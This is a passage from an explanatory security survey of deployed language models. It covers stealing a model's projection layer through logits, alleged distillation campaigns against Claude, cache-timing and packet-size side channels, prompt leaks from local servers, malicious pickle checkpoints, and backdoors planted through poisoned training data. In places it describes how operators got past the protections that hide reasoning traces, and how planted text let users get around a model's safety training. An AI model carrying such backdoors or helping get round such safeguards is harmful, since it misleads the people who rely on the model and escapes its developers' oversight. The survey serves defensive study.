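An attacker without access to the stored weights may still be able to calculate some of them. A language model's earlier layers turn the context into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, g. The last large step multiplies g by a matrix called the projection layer, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry in g. The result, z = Wg, is a list of scores called logits, one for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

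W has many more rows than columns. In LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while the hidden vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the version. Each response is therefore a list of 32,000 numbers computed from only a few thousand numbers.

Suppose an attacker collects the logits for many prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WG, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors for those prompts. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can choose so that none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and W has one column per hidden dimension. So the rank of Q can't exceed the hidden dimension, however many responses the attacker collects. With enough varied prompts, it will almost always equal the hidden dimension.

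A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions illustrates this. The rows of W for tokens A to E are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2). A token's logit is the product of the first numbers in its row and the hidden vector, plus the product of the second numbers.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
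| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, −3) | 1 | −3 | −2 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. For every token, the third response's logit equals the second's minus twice the first's, and any fourth response would also be some combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden dimension is two. The attacker can also predict logits they haven't seen. If they have seen only the logits for A and B in the third response, just one combination of the first two responses fits them, and it gives −2, 5 and −5 for the remaining tokens.

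The first two responses also reveal most of W. Placed side by side, they form a matrix equal to W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. More queries would not determine the unknown matrix, because a model with a stretched or rotated W, and hidden vectors adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same responses.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on models that OpenAI offered in January 2024. Computers round numbers, so Q never has an exactly limited rank. The researchers therefore calculated its singular values, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. For five of six open models of known size, the result was within one of the true dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed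 that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

No known commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, which developers use to steer a model's output. A large bias could push an unlikely token into the top five, and the customer could then subtract the bias. Log-probabilities differ from logits by an unknown amount, but that amount is the same for every token in a response, so subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels it.

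Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire projection layer of two OpenAI models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12. This confirmed for the first time that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had approved the experiments and checked the results.

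OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss several defences, including a ban on using token biases and log-probabilities in the same query, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Hiding log-probabilities does not stop the attack while token biases remain available, because the researchers could still recover logits by observing which token the model chose under different biases. This took 3.7 queries per logit, whereas the cheaper method recovered four logits per query. Removing token biases would stop these attacks but also deprive honest developers of a useful tool.

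The attack recovers only a small part of a model. At LLaMA's dimensions, the projection layer contains about 2% of the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.4% of the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past this last layer and no immediate practical consequence of knowing its weights. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the layer beneath, but to measure it rather than recover its weights. If that layer is narrow and nonlinear, the responses vary in fewer independent ways than their rank suggests, and an attacker could detect the bottleneck from that difference.

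Any use of a model that returns logits also discloses information about its weights, because each set of logits gives the caller a set of equations about them. How quickly a caller can collect these equations depends on the interface, which, as Zhou and colleagues note, determines what a caller can observe. The provider therefore has to treat seemingly harmless API options as decisions about confidentiality. If the API returns only text and does not accept logit biases, a customer learns far less about the weights, although the text may be all that a competitor wants.

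### Learning from the answers themselves

Carlini and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two aims of model stealing. In a fidelity attack, the copy should give the same output as the original for every input. In an accuracy attack, the copy only has to perform as well as the original in some area of interest. A competitor who wants a good coding assistant needs only accuracy, so the copy's weights can be entirely different from the original's.

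Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, serves this purpose, but it is also a normal technique. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, calls it "not inherently nefarious" and notes that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academic researchers also distil the major companies' models.

In February 2026, the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly used services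 that resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts.

The requests focused on coding, tool use, and reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can supply the reward signal for training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

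According to Anthropic, the campaigns then grew. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). That is up to about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with roughly 700 in the February figures. The September report named seven companies, including the three from February.

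When TechInformed published its article, none of those three had publicly answered the February allegations or replied to the press. Alibaba had not responded in June when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked it for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The Global Times article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used way of compressing models and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic named three months later. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed similar accusations in a White House memo as "pure slander".

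Anthropic made the accusation, holds the logs, and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its February post describes the types of evidence, such as network addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that pointed to particular staff, but does not publish the underlying records. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation in a joint advisory in September. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. Their support makes the attribution more credible, but they are also a party to the US-China rivalry. It seems well supported that somebody ran large coordinated campaigns, but it is much less clear how much the campaigns improved the other companies' models.

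In an influential 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers might gain little by training a model on a proprietary model's outputs. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training data did not cover heavily, they had closed little or none of the gap in ability with ChatGPT.

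That qualification matters a great deal now because Anthropic describes its attackers as covering a few tasks very heavily. Even at 100 tokens per exchange, which is short, 16 million exchanges amount to 1.6 billion tokens, over ten times the largest dataset in the 2023 experiment. The September figure for Alibaba alone would be about a hundred times as large.

Newer evidence suggests that worked reasoning transfers better than style. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a Qwen model of the same size reached only 47%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could use its full reasoning. Customers of a closed model often get only the answer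 or a summary of the reasoning, which would explain why the alleged campaigns went after reasoning traces. The 2023 finding is therefore a poor guide to what a targeted campaign can achieve in 2026, though this evidence does not measure what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba gained from Claude.

### Disclosure, breach of contract or neither

Suppose a company opens an account in its own name, pays for a million answers and uses them to train a model, which the provider's terms forbid. The provider intended the company to have the answers and objects only to the training. Under ITU's definition, nothing was disclosed without authorization, and the company's conduct is most naturally described as a breach of contract.

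The alleged fraud complicates this somewhat, but the false accounts are better treated as an identity problem. A company that hides behind false accounts is not an authorized recipient, so even a routine answer about spreadsheets has technically reached the wrong party. However, the provider sells the same answer to almost anyone else and is not trying to keep it secret.

Extracting Claude's private reasoning is a clearer case of disclosure. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning before answering, and Moonshot got around protections meant to hide reasoning traces from customers. If so, they obtained information that Anthropic had withheld. DeepSeek's earlier prompts, which asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, are harder to classify because Claude wrote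 new text in response, which may or may not have resembled the reasoning it would have done privately.

In another case, neither description may fit the company that did the training. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports an allegation that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts may never have held an account or agreed to Anthropic's terms. The vendor may have broken a contract, but if it obtained the transcripts as an ordinary customer, nobody had to break in or impersonate anyone.

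The weights remain confidential throughout a distillation campaign, but the provider loses exclusive possession of a capability. This loss comes closest to Parker's category of "possession or control". Distillation would count as a breach of confidentiality if the capability itself were the secret, but every useful answer to an ordinary customer, such as a furniture shop, also discloses some of that capability. The category would then no longer separate an attack from normal business.

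Companies have to act on these distinctions even if the theory is unsettled. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) makes distillation its own class in a taxonomy for a hypothetical model provider, and assigns detected cases to the legal and policy team and stolen keys to the security team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and fraud. Both treat distillation more as a forbidden use of the service than as a leak.

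Enforcement then depends on recognising a user's purpose, which individual requests rarely reveal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Lee notes that a genuine researcher can resemble a distiller. He trained a detector of malicious sessions on simulated traffic and scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels, but only 0.313 against the delayed and noisy labels that a provider's staff would have. Because the traffic was simulated, the higher score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on real attackers. The lower score illustrates a problem that real providers share, since they seldom learn for certain who was distilling.

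One could object that this problem is not new, because permitted acts have long added up to a loss that confidentiality does not describe well. Anyone can scrape an airline's fares one page at a time until they have the whole table, even though the airline makes each page public. An engineer can buy a rival's pump and take it apart. US trade-secret law expressly permits that kind of reverse engineering, and sellers who want more protection have to rely on patents or contracts.

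The objection is right about the structure of the problem, and it is a good reason not to invent a special AI category for every collection of purchased answers. Airlines and model companies also use similar remedies, such as rate limits, terms of service and account checks. The objection also shows that use can be separated from disclosure only for some assets, such as a bank's accounts, where each customer needs only a small part of the whole.

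The extent of copying is harder to measure for distillation than for fare scraping. A scraper obtains only the fares it requests, so the airline can count the pages and calculate how much of its fare table was copied. A distilled model can also answer questions that nobody asked the original, and how many it answers well depends on the copier's own model and training methods. Anthropic can therefore count 151 million exchanges but cannot determine what share of Claude's ability they transferred.

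## Confidentiality of prompts and answers on shared servers

A customer's question to the furniture shop's assistant is a more ordinary secret than a model's capabilities. Only the shop and the provider need to know it. If another tenant or a stranger on the same café network learns what the customer asked, that person has obtained information without authorization, which fits ITU's definition of confidentiality as written. The remedy depends on which component leaked the question, and the definition does not identify it. A shared cache, the sizes of network packets, the serving software and the provider itself can each disclose a prompt, and fixing one of these leaks does not fix the others.

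### How response times reveal another tenant's prompt

Before a model produces the first word of an answer, it processes the whole context. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The server stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every word of the answer. In nearly all chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same first 3,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens, even if the rest of the prompts differ.

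Many servers keep the cache after a request finishes and reuse it when another prompt has the same opening, which is called prefix sharing. The match has to be exact from the first token, so adding "Hello" to the front of a prompt prevents reuse. Reuse saves computation and usually makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. If tenants share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed opening and infer from an unusually fast first token that somebody else recently sent the same text.

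*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports how much caching sped up responses on a server the researchers ran themselves. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 1,150 milliseconds to produce its first token for a new prompt, and 47 milliseconds when the cache already held the prompt's opening. Suppose a clinic shares such a server with other tenants, and each of its requests starts with a patient's name followed by a long standard form. An attacker who knows the form sends it with the name Anna Berg at the top. Assume a network delay of 78 milliseconds, the average in the paper's long-distance test. If the clinic has just asked about her, the whole prompt matches the cache and the first token arrives after about 125 milliseconds. If it has not, the match ends at the name and the first token takes about 1,228 milliseconds.

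The order of the text matters because, if the name came after the form, right and wrong guesses would both match almost everything, and the attacker would have to detect the time saved on only one or two tokens.

Commercial services are also noisier than this example. In one test of the provider Fireworks, Fahey (2026) recorded averages of 428 milliseconds without a cache hit and 386 with one in *CacheProbe*. Ordinary variation can hide this 42-millisecond gap in a single request, so researchers compare hundreds of requests with different random prompts. An attacker interested in one patient cannot simply repeat the test, because the first attempt puts the guess into the cache and later hits may come from the attacker's own request.

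In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers in September and early October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured how long the first token took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, using a very strict threshold for statistical significance.

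Researchers tested 17 providers and detected caching at 8, of which 7 shared a cache across all users. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within a customer's organization. OpenAI did the same for its chat model, but it counts among the seven because it shared a cache across all users for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The count of eight may be too low, since DeepSeek's API reported cache hits that the researchers could not detect from response times.

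The embedding model's cache also revealed that the model processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI had not published. Two prompts with different endings can share keys and values only if the model works this way. The same timing difference thus disclosed both a user's information and OpenAI's, which supports the decision by Zhou and colleagues to separate the provider's secrets from the user's.

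A cache hit lets an attacker confirm a guess about a prompt, but not read the prompt itself. Gu and colleagues tried to extend guesses one token at a time and could not do it reliably, because a single wrong token prevents every later match. They thought that known templates with blanks for personal details, like the clinic's form, might be easier targets. Fahey writes that attackers could reconstruct whole prompts token by token and wrongly credits Gu and colleagues with demonstrating this.

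After the audit, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before Gu and colleagues published. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, using one model from each, and found no cache sharing between accounts.

Fahey found that users shared caches again when he sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many users' requests to providers under its own credentials. A provider that separates caches by account then treats all these users as a single customer. At Groq, every test prompt from one OpenRouter user produced a cache hit for another. At Fireworks the timings showed clear sharing, while at OpenAI only 4.8% of requests between users produced a hit. When users supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter, the caches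 were separate again. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing after giving the company access.

### The cost of separate caches

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They argue that this would keep much of the speed, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. They did not measure how much speed it would keep, which depends on who counts as a user.

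Suppose the furniture shop's instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and 100 customers each cause three requests in one hour. If the cache keeps its entries for the whole hour, the server has to process the following number of instruction tokens.

| Arrangement | Instruction tokens processed | Who could test guesses about a customer's question |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse between requests | 600,000 | Nobody |
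| A cache for each of the shop's customers | 200,000 | Nobody else |
| A cache for each account with the provider | 2,000 | The shop's other customers |
| One cache for all tenants | 2,000 | Any tenant |
| Selective sharing: instructions shared within the account, customers' text kept apart | 2,000 | Nobody else |

In this example, separating accounts adds no processing, because no other tenant uses the shop's instructions. Separating the shop's customers from each other requires a hundred times as much processing of the instructions, which selective sharing avoids. A cache shared by all tenants saves more processing than separate account caches only when many accounts send the same text, such as the standing instructions of a popular coding tool, and a provider could share that text selectively too.

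Selective sharing depends on somebody correctly marking which text is safe to share. A programmer who puts the customer's name into the shared instructions reopens the leak. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Fahey measured how much selective sharing would save on real traffic, so the table shows only that the saving could be large.

A provider could instead delay cache hits until they are as slow as misses. It would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster responses. The delay would also fail to hide cache hits if the API still reported the number of cached tokens, as some do because cached tokens are cheaper. Fahey's evidence of sharing at Groq came from that number, since the timings were inconclusive. For gateways, he proposes that each request carry an identifier for the individual user and that the provider keep a separate cache for each identifier.

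### What packet sizes reveal

An eavesdropper on the network does not need an account with the provider. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides a message's content but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a roughly constant amount. Length reveals little if the whole answer arrives at once, but chat services usually stream answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it.

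Suppose the assistant replies "Your sofa arrives on Tuesday." and each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of other data. Most tokens include the space before the word.

| Token | Your | sofa | arrives | on | Tuesday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including any space | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 104 | 105 | 108 | 103 | 108 | 101 |

The eavesdropper subtracts 100 from each packet size to get the token lengths. These lengths are enough to tell "Tuesday" from "Monday", which is one letter shorter, but not "sofa" from "desk", which has the same number of letters. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed the possibilities by training language models to translate sequences of token lengths into English. One model reconstructed the opening sentence, and another reconstructed each later sentence using the previous reconstruction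 as context. The predictable style of AI assistants helped, and the attackers could collect examples of it by using the service themselves.

The researchers reported that they accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%, but their detailed results show that these figures apply only to the first segment of a response, roughly its first sentence. For whole responses, the figures were 5.5% and 38%. They also judged topic inference leniently, counting a sentence about alcohol's effect on sleep patterns as a success when the original was about its effect on liver function. An employer or insurer might still find the incorrect sentence informative.

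Some services add random text to each token's packet to hide the token's length, as the network company Cloudflare began doing in 2024. But an eavesdropper can identify the topic of a conversation without recovering its words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 commercially available models. The task was to distinguish questions about whether money laundering is legal from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on the area under the precision–recall curve.

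McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms for the same number of models. This projection should be treated with caution because a sample of some 11,000 is far too small to confirm such a low error rate. Even to be right about 95% of the conversations it flagged, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one unrelated conversation in a million.

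OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences and compared them on cases where they worked unusually poorly. In those cases, none lowered the classifier's score by more than five percentage points. Random padding reduced it from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time, which worked much better for most other models, reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers still thought padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

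In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only packet data from unprotected traffic to identify which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent. Their accuracy was 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a group of cooperating AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran open models on their own server, so the experiment does not test the commercial fixes of 2025. It also used only ten different prompts of each kind, far less variety than real users produce.

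All this is traffic analysis in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, so it belongs under confidentiality. But that category records only that a disclosure occurred, and a provider deciding whether to pay for fake packets also needs to know how much an eavesdropper learns and how reliably.

### Whether local models keep prompts private

Running a model on one's own computer avoids both the provider and the network path to it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this keeps prompts private, using two popular desktop applications, LM Studio and Ollama, and the serving program llama.cpp. They saw neither application send prompts to an outside service, but the prompts leaked in other ways.

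Prompts stayed in memory after the model answered because the software copies a prompt several times while preparing it and does not overwrite the old copies. After twelve users had taken turns on one server, researchers recovered prompts from eleven of them. Clearing selected parts of memory removed 69% of the leftover text, but some text from each of the eleven users remained. Text also remained in ordinary memory when part of the computation was moved to a graphics processor.

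In the configuration the researchers tested, LM Studio also wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, and they could read those prompts days later. When they changed one setting, the log stopped recording prompts. They found no such records from Ollama.

These two leaks require access to the computer. A malicious program running under the owner's account could read the memory or the log, but it could often read the owner's documents as well. Running the model locally probably removes the main risk for a person with a private laptop. It offers less protection in an office where several people share one local server.

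On a shared server, Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp's optional feature for saving conversations. In all 200 trials, a client with a valid key could load a conversation that another client had saved. When the attacker then asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the victim's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. The server authenticated both clients but never checked whether the saved conversation belonged to the client requesting it. In STRIDE's terms, the missing control was authorization, and the result was a loss of confidentiality.

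Running a model on a local server does not always limit access to people in the same office. In July 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, though that count does not show how many held private prompts.

### Protection from the provider

TLS protects a prompt only until the server decrypts it. In an ordinary service, the provider can read every prompt and answer, and so can any reseller that relays them. Whether this violates confidentiality depends on what the customer has authorized. A hospital may allow a provider to compute on patient records but forbid the provider's staff to read them, and an ordinary service enforces that restriction only through contracts and internal rules.

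Confidential computing uses hardware to keep prompts and answers confidential on shared servers. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that isolates code and data from the operating system and the cloud operator's administrators. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such systems, some of which protect part of a program and others a whole virtual machine. For large models, the protection also has to cover the graphics processor, because it holds the weights and the key-value cache during inference.

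The customer also needs evidence that the protection is switched on, which remote attestation provides. The chip measures the code it has loaded, usually by computing a hash, and signs the result together with details of the hardware and its firmware. The customer's software sends the prompt only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value.

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is trustworthy. If the approved code writes prompts to an outside log, the hardware will still run it and the prompts will leak. Somebody has to inspect the code and publish the expected measurement. Attestation can also help prove which model ran, which is a matter of integrity rather than confidentiality.

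Forough and colleagues point out that document stores, outside tools and other connections usually lie wholly or partly outside the protected area, so a prompt may leave protection as soon as an agent uses it in a search. Packet sizes also remain visible on the network. A protected server that shares its cache between tenants would still respond faster to a correct guess at another tenant's prompt, because the isolation keeps out administrators but doesn't hide response times.

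Alternatively, cryptographic methods let the provider compute on data it cannot read. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, so an answer that now takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism for protecting against the provider needed the provider's cooperation. The provider chooses the machines, decides what runs on them and would have to support the attestation checks or the cryptographic protocol. A customer that buys through a reseller also needs the reseller's cooperation, because the prompt has to stay encrypted until it reaches the protected server. Without that cooperation, a customer can remove names and account numbers before sending a prompt, or run an open-weight model on its own machines and take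 responsibility for the logs, memory and access checks.

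## Integrity of model files, served outputs and bills

Customers that run an open-weight model on their own machines need to know that they downloaded the right file, while those that rent a model need to know that the provider runs the promised model and counts the tokens correctly. Both checks need a known correct state for comparison. The publisher can supply one for a file, but an answer can only be compared with the range of wordings that the promised model might have produced, and only the provider can see some of the tokens on the bill.

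### Hashes and signatures

A customer can check a downloaded file by computing its cryptographic hash and comparing it with the one the publisher listed. However, an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

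A model usually consists of several files, and replacing any of them could change its behaviour. A different tokenizer, for example, would split the same text into different tokens. The signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore lists the hash of every file in the bundle, including weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and puts one signature on the whole list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA describes signing each version of a model this way.

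A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, which is what ITU means by data integrity. This is useful because users cannot spot tampering by reading a model, which Google (2025) calls an "uninspectable collection of weights". But a signature does not protect users if the file was already harmful when the publisher signed it.

### Checkpoints that run code

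A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. Some checkpoint formats contain only numbers and descriptions of them, but others also contain instructions. The best-known format with instructions is pickle, which Python uses to save almost any kind of object. When someone loads a pickle file, Python follows its instructions in order. Most rebuild ordinary data, while others import a function from the user's machine and call it with arguments stored in the file. Libraries need this ability to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the machine while the file is loading, before the model is used.

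In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) scanned a copy of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, for over three months. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset loading scripts, which run when a user loads the data, among more than 176,000 datasets. Some gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and others stole browser passwords or collected information about the system. These counts include only attacks the scanner could recognise.

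*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and it checked files more carefully instead of relying on their extensions. Developers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the older files remain.

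Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by leaving no place for arbitrary code. The software that reads them could still have bugs, so Ibrahim and colleagues, in the study of local models described earlier, ran more than 12 million tests on a GGUF loader in 24 hours. The loader did not crash or accept any malformed files. This is encouraging, but one day of testing cannot rule out a flaw.

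Users of pickle files have to rely on restricted loaders and scanners. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the loader in PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has refused by default to call functions outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models that Qin and colleagues tested, because legitimate and malicious models can call the same functions. Users will probably start ignoring warnings that appear on a quarter of safe files.

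Signing model files helps users detect impersonation. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked access tokens to upload files from a reputable account, or who register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. A user who insisted on that organisation's signature would notice the impersonation. But a malicious checkpoint published under the attacker's own name can have a matching hash and a valid signature, which confirm only that it is the file the attacker uploaded.

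Zhou and colleagues address this by including in service integrity the requirement that a model file run only its declared computation. The file is then compared with that declaration instead of with an earlier copy. A format that cannot hold code meets this requirement by design, regardless of who signed the file.

### Backdoors in correctly signed models

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or a sign that it is working on government software. The weight file contains no hidden program, so the Safetensors format does not protect against backdoors.

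*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The word "secret" makes this definition broader than ITU's. Banerjee and Aarne worry, among other things, about executives who train their company's model to serve their own interests. An executive may have all the permissions needed to do this, in which case the change is secret but not unauthorized.

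If an attacker plants poisoned text on public web pages and a developer trains a model on it, training turns that text and the rest of the data into small adjustments spread across the weights. The developer then hashes and signs the finished file. Every later check of the hash and signature succeeds because the file has not changed since it was signed. The developer has no clean version to compare it with, and training one would require knowing which text to leave out.

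Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggest that a similarly small number could poison a language model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since today's leading models are much larger, but if it holds, the malicious documents would be harder to find as datasets grow. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get around the model's safety training.

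Inspecting the training data catches some attacks, but Banerjee and Aarne report two recent results that show its limits. In one, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even with a full explanation of the attack. In the other, a model generalised from its training examples and learned a trigger and a harmful response that appeared nowhere in the data. Signing the dataset would not have helped in either case, because a signature records which examples the developer used, and the difficulty is predicting what a model will learn from them.

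Signing works much better against a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against this is to sign checkpoints at each stage of development. A developer can also detect crude changes to the weights, such as added random noise, by comparing the model with saved checkpoints and their test results. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise list replacing a model and training on poisoned data as different supply-chain risks.

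Calling both integrity attacks is reasonable under the broad definition, which requires a system to work as intended, but a signature can solve only one of the two problems for a buyer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend records of where training data came from, tests of the model's behaviour, examination of its weights and monitoring during use. They regard all four as underdeveloped.

### When a served model counts as the right one

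A customer who rents a model never sees its files and has to judge the service by what comes back. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions, which must hold for every request x in a given workload:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M* is the model in the contract, and S is whatever actually handles the requests. S(x) and M*(x) are their probability distributions over complete responses to x. D measures the distance between these distributions, and ε is the largest distance the parties accept. In the second condition, c is the charge, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumes, and π is the published price for that number. Together, the conditions require the served model to behave almost exactly like the promised one and the customer to pay the listed price for the tokens used.

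Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has only three possible replies to the question about the sofa. Let D be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities, and let ε be 5%.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Distance from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Same model on other hardware | 58% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Cheaper model | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

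The cheaper model violates the contract, but a customer who receives reply C cannot tell, because all three systems sometimes produce it. No single reply can reveal the violation, because it is a property of the distribution of replies.

The tolerance is necessary because an honest provider cannot reproduce the probabilities exactly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the harmless differences to batching, hardware and kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real servers keep more digits, but they also perform billions of operations, and the batch size or type of chip can change their order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny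 difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

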